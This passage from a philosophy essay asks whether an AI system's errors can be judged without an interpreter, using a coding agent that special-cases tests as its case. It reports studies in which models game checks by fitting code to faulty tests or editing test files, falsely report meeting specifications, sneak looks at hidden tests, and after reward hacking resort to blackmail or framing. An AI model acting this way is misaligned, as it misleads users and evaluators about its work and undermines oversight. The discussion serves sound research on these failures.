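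The chain is less helpful when its links give a system conflicting functions. The GPT-2 model with the reversed reward had the function of writing text that people would rate highly, because its developers intended that, and the function of writing text that people would rate badly, because it was trained to do so. Another reader of Demski's post suggests distinguishing between the processes that a process creates intentionally and those it creates unintentionally. By that standard, the model's tendency to write explicit text is unintended. The distinction is useful for deciding whom to blame, but it doesn't make the trained function any less real, and an engineer could better predict the model's next answer from its training than from its developers' intentions.

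The two versions of the third step give different results for derived functions. The adding machine's function depends on the engineer's original intention but not on her later opinions about the machine. An intention-based function therefore passes only the weaker version of the no-interpreter test. A function that comes from training, such as AlphaGo Zero's function of winning, can pass both versions, provided the auditor describes winning as whatever the scoring program marked with a 1.

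### Words that already have a meaning

A language model's output is a special case, because the words in it had meanings before the model existed. If a chatbot prints "Napoleon died in 1831", the sentence is false because he died in 1821, and a user can't make it true by taking "1831" to mean 1821. Grindrod argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that a model's outputs can have meaning in this way even if its internal states have none. A model prints a word partly because of how people have used it, whereas English plays no part in explaining the path of an ant that happens to trace out a sentence on a beach.

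Grindrod tests this idea on two theories of language. Gareth Evans held that a name belongs to a public practice, with a body of information about the thing named. Producers of the practice can meet the thing and add to the information, while consumers only draw on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and people still use it to talk about him. Grindrod thinks that language models are consumers of every name they use. His version drops Evans's requirement that a speaker intend to take part in the practice.

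The other theory is Millikan's account of language, which holds that a word or grammatical form survives because its use benefits both speakers and hearers. On this account, statements have the function of giving hearers true beliefs, and each one gets this function from the history of such statements, whatever the speaker has in mind. A language model that has learned why people use a word where they do can continue that history. Grindrod denies that a simple program can do this if it picks each word based only on the previous word. This line seems hard to draw, since such a program prints "York" after "New" because people have long used "New York" to talk about the city.

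Cappelen and Dever also think facts outside a system can help settle what its outputs mean. They consider applying to AI an earlier version of Evans's theory, on which information can be about something because it came from that thing, even if it describes something else better. SmartCredit's file on Lucie could then be about her even if most of its entries were false, because they came from records of her. That would establish that the score of 550 is about her, but not what it measures.

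*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Steffen Koch's argument that a model inherits the reference of a name from the people who wrote its training text, much as someone who overhears a conversation about Botticelli can then talk about him. It argues that training uses these texts only as data about which words follow which, so the chain of communication breaks. On its view, ChatGPT's sentences are true or false because its designers built it to produce true ones. The paper compares ChatGPT to a thermostat that displays the temperature as 70.3 degrees Fahrenheit. The thermostat has no intentions, but its display states a truth because it is working as its designers meant it to.

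Suppose a firm builds a model to fill the pages of prop newspapers for films, without caring whether the text is true, and the model prints the sentence about Napoleon. Grindrod's view implies that the sentence is false, which seems right, since an actor who read and believed it would be misinformed. But the model hasn't failed at anything its makers wanted it to do. Public language supplies a standard of correctness for the sentence, and something else, such as training or design, has to explain whether the model was supposed to print a true one. An auditor also can't learn from the sentence's meaning what any state inside the network represents.

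The audit classifies English speakers mainly as causes of this standard. Demski describes a society-wide process that keeps words meaningful, so that if he says "wire" when he means a hose, somebody will correct him. No single listener can change what the word means. Ambiguous words are different. If a chatbot prints "Tom Jones is still popular", it may mean the singer or the novel. We would ask what a human speaker had in mind. Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events, including how the conversation continues, can settle what a word referred to. The chatbot's own output might settle the matter if it goes on to discuss the singer's concerts, but if only the user's reply settles it, the user is an interpreter.

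### Are intentions natural facts?

A defender of intention-based standards can reply that designers and users are part of nature too. If an intention is a brain state that gets its content from selection or some other natural fact, then a standard that depends on intentions ultimately depends on natural facts. Such a standard could even pass the clean-base test, since the theorist would have explained the intentions without assuming meaning.

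This reply is sound but incomplete, because explaining machine errors this way also requires explaining human intentions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* doesn't need selected functions for AI systems because it starts from people who already have purposes. It doesn't offer a theory of how those purposes get their content, and it leaves the biological theories in place. Someone who also rejects teleosemantics for people would need another natural account of designers' intentions, or would have to take intentions as basic.

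The reply also doesn't change the result of the no-interpreter test. If the owner of the coin machine can turn 95 correct acceptances into 95 errors just by thinking of the machine differently, the verdict depends on an interpreter, even if his thought is as physical as the coins. A naturalist who accepts such a standard can no longer claim that the machine can be wrong regardless of what anyone takes it to be doing. She can still say that the error is real, as Baker does about malfunctions.

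Finally, a standard that comes from intentions can't be more determinate than those intentions. Kripke's sceptic could ask what makes it true that the calculator's designer meant addition by "add". A company with thousands of employees is likely to have more ordinary gaps in its intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* uses John Searle's idea of collective intentionality to explain how a bank's automatic emails can refer to a particular customer when no employee is thinking of him. This explanation works because the bank's employees and customers agree on what the emails are for. But a company that deploys a "helpful" chatbot may never have considered whether a comforting falsehood counts as helping a frightened patient. If the standard comes only from intentions, and nobody's intention covers this case, there is no fact about whether the chatbot made an error.

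## Working through one case: a coding agent that games its tests

Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, on 1,000 programming tasks. Each task comes with tests that the agent can see, and the agent gets a reward whenever its code passes them. By the end of training, its code passes the tests in every task. In 960 tasks, the code solves the problem. In the other 40, it only checks for the test inputs and returns stored answers, which programmers call special-casing.

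A customer then asks the agent for a function that sorts lists of numbers, and gives it ten tests. The agent writes a function that stores the right answers for those ten lists and returns any other list unchanged, so it passes all ten tests. The customer also has five tests hidden from the agent. Two of the hidden lists are already in order, so the function passes those tests and fails the other three. Did the agent make an error?

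### A verdict from each account

The agent's dispositions don't determine whether it is trying to sort lists and failing or trying to satisfy the tests and succeeding. A complete record of them would show when the agent special-cases, but it would fit both descriptions.

The feedback account yields a standard of correctness if the agent works in a loop. Suppose it runs the ten tests, reads how many fail, edits its code and runs them again until none fail. The number of failing tests is then a plausible controlled variable with a reference value of zero, which the agent has reached. The loop gets no feedback from the hidden tests, so failing three of them isn't an error by this standard.

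Powers's test could overturn this verdict. To run it, an experimenter would include a visible test that contradicts the customer's request. An agent that controls the number of failing tests will change its code to fit the faulty test, while one that controls agreement with the request will leave the test failing. Ozer and Nti (2026) ran an experiment much like this in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. One task asked for a function that recognises palindromes regardless of case and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

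OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol changed its code to pass the faulty test in 103 of 120 runs, and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in all 120. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did, and they reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 runs. So models with the same tools and instructions seem to control different quantities. Ozer and Nti later added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over the tests. In 280 runs with that sentence, none of the seven models they tried changed its code to fit the faulty test, so the sentence seems to have changed the models' target. They hadn't planned this comparison, but the effect is large.

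Self-maintenance doesn't determine whether the sorting function is correct, because the agent's weights will last just as long if the function fails as if it works. It would if the agent had to pay for its own computing and bad code lost it customers.

By the standard of its selection history, the agent as a whole made no error. Passing visible tests earned the reward in all 1,000 tasks, and the agent has passed the visible tests again. It might seem that training mostly selected for solving problems, since that is how the agent passed 96 per cent of the time. But the reward didn't distinguish solving from special-casing. Group relative policy optimisation, a common method for training language models, shows what this means in practice. The training program makes several attempts at the same task and compares the reward for each attempt with the average:

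push on an attempt = its reward − average reward for the group.

Suppose four of eight attempts solve the task, two special-case the tests and two fail. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.75. Each of the six passing attempts gets a push of 0.25, however it passed, and each failing attempt gets −0.75. If no attempt solves the task and two special-case the tests, the average falls to 0.25 and those two each get a push of 0.75. Many versions then rescale these numbers. Special-casing therefore gets the largest push on tasks the agent can't yet solve.

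The raters sometimes preferred a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth, but these tests never scored special-casing higher than a working solution. Training gave the agent no reason to prefer solving problems, though it didn't teach the agent to avoid solving them.

More facts about the agent's history could reverse the verdict. If the company trained ten versions of the agent and kept the one that passed the most hidden tests, it selected this agent for passing hidden tests, and the sorting function is a failure. The agent's internal states need a separate verdict. One of them may have the function of tracking whether the code does what the customer asked, because this information helped in the 960 tasks. If that state represents the code as sorting any list, it misrepresents the code under Millikan's rule, even though the agent as a whole did what training rewarded. If it represents the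 code as working for only ten lists, it doesn't misrepresent anything.

The deployment function gives the verdict most people would expect, that the agent has made an error, because the customer is using it to get a function that sorts lists and it hasn't produced one. This verdict depends on what she wants, and another customer could want the opposite. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) needed code that passed a visible test and failed hidden ones for *Inoculation Prompting*, which studied how models learn to write such code. For a customer with that need, a function that sorted every list would be an error.

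The table compares the accounts using the five tests for a natural standard. "Weak" ownership requires only that the system itself use the information its states carry, while "strict" ownership requires that the standard matter to the system.

| Account | Verdict on the agent | Room for error | Determinacy | Clean base | No interpreter | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositions alone | None | No | No | Yes | Yes, but only because there is no verdict | No standard to own |
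| Feedback control | No error | Yes, while the loop works | Partly: it depends on which disturbances count | Yes | Yes, if nobody's purpose decides which disturbances count | Weak |
| Self-maintenance | None | Yes, though lasting damage is hard to explain | Partly: it depends on where the system ends | Yes | Yes | Strict, but this agent doesn't maintain itself |
| Selection history | No error by the agent as a whole; a state inside it may misrepresent | Yes | Only with a rule for choosing between properties that fit the history | Yes | Yes for the history; disputed for the choice of rule | Weak |
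| Deployment function | Error | Yes | Only as far as people's purposes are | No, unless a further theory explains those purposes | No | No |

The sorting function is plainly an error on only one account, and that account needs an interpreter. This doesn't have to matter to the customer, who wanted a working function and can say so. But an auditor can't use the failed hidden tests as evidence that the agent fell short of a standard of its own.

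### When exploits change the score

METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, faced a similar choice when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

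METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives about 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. Counting those attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model probably wasn't far beyond its rivals.

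METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. METR is an interpreter here, because the constraints are the ones it expected. That is reasonable for a measurement meant to help people learn which tasks a model can do for them. Attempts that METR counts as cheating were successes by the standard of whatever the scoring program accepts.

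Choosing a standard doesn't establish what the model can do, though. A model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly, in which case counting the attempt as a failure would underestimate its ability. Discarding the attempt avoids that mistake but loses evidence, and METR was left with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. To find out whether the model could have solved them, METR would need to rerun them in a way that prevented cheating or gave the model no reason to cheat.

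### When the tests are wrong

Hidden tests can be wrong too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark of 500 problems taken from reports of real faults in open-source software. A model being tested sees a description of the problem and the existing code, but not the tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems.

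In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, because they required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide, because they checked for things the description didn't specify. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others.

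These 138 problems weren't a random sample, since they were selected based on o3's failures. The share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark could be much lower than 59.4 per cent, but the 82 flawed problems in this sample already make up 16 per cent of the full 500. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

So before calling the sorting function an error, an auditor should read the three tests it failed. In this case the tests are sound, because the function returned unsorted lists. But if one test had also required the function to remove duplicates, which the customer's request didn't mention, a function that sorted every list correctly could have failed it. If the customer had wanted duplicates removed and forgotten to say so, the function would have done what she asked for but not what she wanted, and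 the deployment account would have to specify whether her request or what she wanted sets the standard.

Passing a hidden test can be misleading as well. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. One problem's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't clearly call for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. The code probably passed because the answer was in the model's training text, so the pass is poor evidence that the model could solve a new problem of the same kind.

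Unclear requests also seem to encourage special-casing. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task), tested three commercial coding agents. All three exploited their tests far more often on ambiguous problems than on unambiguous ones. An agent that can't tell from the description what its program should do has little to go on except the tests. Calling the result an error then requires choosing one reading of the description, and the description may not favour that reading.

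### Do models treat exploits as violations?

Perhaps the agent has its own standard, by which special-casing is wrong. Ozer and Nti's experiment provides some evidence for this. Five of their seven models changed their code to fit the faulty test or edited the test file, in a total of 467 runs. Two AI models, xAI's Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol, read the reasoning and reports from these runs, so GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own runs as well as other models'. In 97 per cent of the runs, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test and the specification conflicted. In 34 per cent it called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 35 per cent it considered whether anyone would notice.

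These figures show that the agents could often classify their actions as violations, but Ozer and Nti's use of "cheating" is open to question. Under the instructions, the agent had to follow the specification, but the task would also be accepted when all tests passed. One model reasoned that the tests were "the source of truth", which isn't an absurd reading of those instructions. The violation is clearer in the 27 runs in which agents edited the test file despite instructions not to.

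The models' answers to questions about shortcuts poorly predicted their behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas about work, yet it changed its code to fit the faulty test in 86 per cent of runs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas, but it fitted its code to the faulty test in 83 of 120 runs. In 70 of those 83 runs it clearly explained the conflict to the user, so a model can disclose an exploit and still use it. Gemini never clearly explained the conflict.

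Describing an exploit differently in training can also change what a model learns from it. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to exploit tests in the company's production training environments went on to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When the training prompts described the exploits as acceptable, the models still exploited the tests but didn't develop the wider misbehaviour.

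Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that it could get a reward only by exploiting them, for example by ending the program before any test ran. They then tested for other misbehaviour, using one scenario where the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to exploit the tests misbehaved more than models that had not, but when the exploits were learned under a prompt calling them acceptable, the two groups scored about the same.

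Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model this attitude before the training began. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents, such as articles saying that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged, and approved more of its own exploits. But after it learned to exploit the tests, it misbehaved more than models not trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour across separate training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The documents changed the model's stated opinion of exploits but did not similarly change whatever linked exploits to other misbehaviour.

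Permission doesn't always have this effect. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiments with several open models at the UK's AI Security Institute. The models consistently learned to exploit tests, but wider misbehaviour followed only in some cases. According to Jose and Stastny, the study found no measurable benefit from prompts that permitted the exploits.

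A theory based on selection can explain part of the effect without assuming that the model has an opinion about exploits. Depending on the prompt, training rewards either special-casing that was permitted or special-casing that wasn't. These are different histories even if the code and the rewards are identical, so they can give the model different functions. Wichers and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a model on special-cased answers. If the training prompts asked for special-casing, the model later did less of it when prompts didn't ask. In the constructed case, an auditor should therefore check what the prompts said in the 40 tasks.

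But this doesn't explain why learning to special-case without permission would lead to blackmail. Jose and Stastny suggest that pre-training had already linked reward hacking with broader misbehaviour. This seems plausible, since human writing often portrays people who cheat as untrustworthy in other ways. Ozer and Nti likewise think their models probably learned their excuses for cheating from human text.

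If they are right, the standard has a human origin, but it could still belong to the model, since people also learn from others that cheating is wrong. It is more useful to ask whether the standard guides what the model does or only how the model describes it. In Ozer and Nti's tasks, the two Claude models described the faulty test as contradicting the specification and left it failing, so the standard seems to have guided their behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol usually recognised the same conflict but changed its code anyway, so it could apparently classify the act as a violation and still do it. The wording of a prompt can also matter more than one would expect if models simply applied a rule about permission. When Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers, replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" in the training prompt made the prompt much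 less effective.

### What authority does a verdict have?

Even if the auditor agrees that the agent did exactly what training selected it to do, the customer's lists are still out of order. The verdict from selection history describes how the agent relates to its training, and gives the customer no reason to accept the function it wrote. A functional norm can also count good behaviour as a failure. If one of her ten tests had been faulty and the agent had left it failing and told her, the agent would have failed at what training rewarded, but she would probably have been grateful.

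Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, distinguishes three ways of going wrong. If a woman falls on the steps outside her house because of arthritis, part of her body has malfunctioned, but she hasn't misrepresented anything. If an optical illusion makes her see ten steps where there are twelve, she has misrepresented the steps, although her eyes and brain are working properly and nobody would blame her. Toribio calls this mindless misrepresentation. In the third case, Joe, a trained logician, knows that London is larger than Paris and that Paris is larger than St. Louis, but says that St. Louis is larger than London. This is a cognitive error, because Joe should have known better and others can ask him to justify what he said.

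A coding agent could go wrong in similar ways. If a disk error scrambles its weights and it prints nonsense, it malfunctions. If the software that runs the tests wrongly reports a pass and the agent repeats this to the customer, the agent commits mindless misrepresentation. The closest parallel to Joe is an agent that works out that its function handles only ten lists and then concludes that the function sorts every list. But an agent that still recognises the limitation and tells the customer that the function sorts every list has misled her, without being mistaken about the function itself. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, 22 per cent of the reports from the 467 runs said or implied that the code followed the specification when it didn't.

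Toribio thinks teleosemantic theories can explain malfunction and mindless misrepresentation but not cognitive error. She uses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A detective follows a shopper and writes down everything he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the list is wrong. But if the shopper's own list doesn't match, the basket is wrong, because that list was supposed to guide what he bought. Toribio compares a speaker's duty to say what is true to the shopper's list. On her view, teleosemantic theories explain only whether a creature succeeds or fails at a practical task. But Joe's statement would be false even if he never did anything that depended on the size of St. Louis.

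Teleosemanticists can reply that they promised to explain only descriptive norms. They set out to explain what makes a belief false, and a theory can do this without explaining why anyone is to blame for holding it. This reply answers the part of Toribio's objection that concerns responsibility. She suggests that a natural account of this kind of normativity may have to wait for a natural account of responsibility. The reply also suits AI systems, since an engineer can establish that an agent's internal state is false without deciding whether software can be responsible for anything.

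The reply doesn't fully answer the part about practical tasks. A teleosemanticist still has to explain why Joe's belief is false when nothing he does depends on it. Millikan's derived functions offer a way to do this, because a new belief can get its content from abilities that proved useful elsewhere, such as the ability to compare sizes. The teleosemanticist then has to show how those abilities combine to give each new belief the right content, and would need to do the same for a coding agent that makes a claim about a program nobody will ever run.

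Even a complete theory of this kind wouldn't settle what the customer should do about the sorting function. She also needs a premise, for example that the company promised her working code, or that her staff will use the sorted lists to decide whom to pay first. Such a premise gives her a reason to reject the function even if the agent did exactly what its training rewarded.
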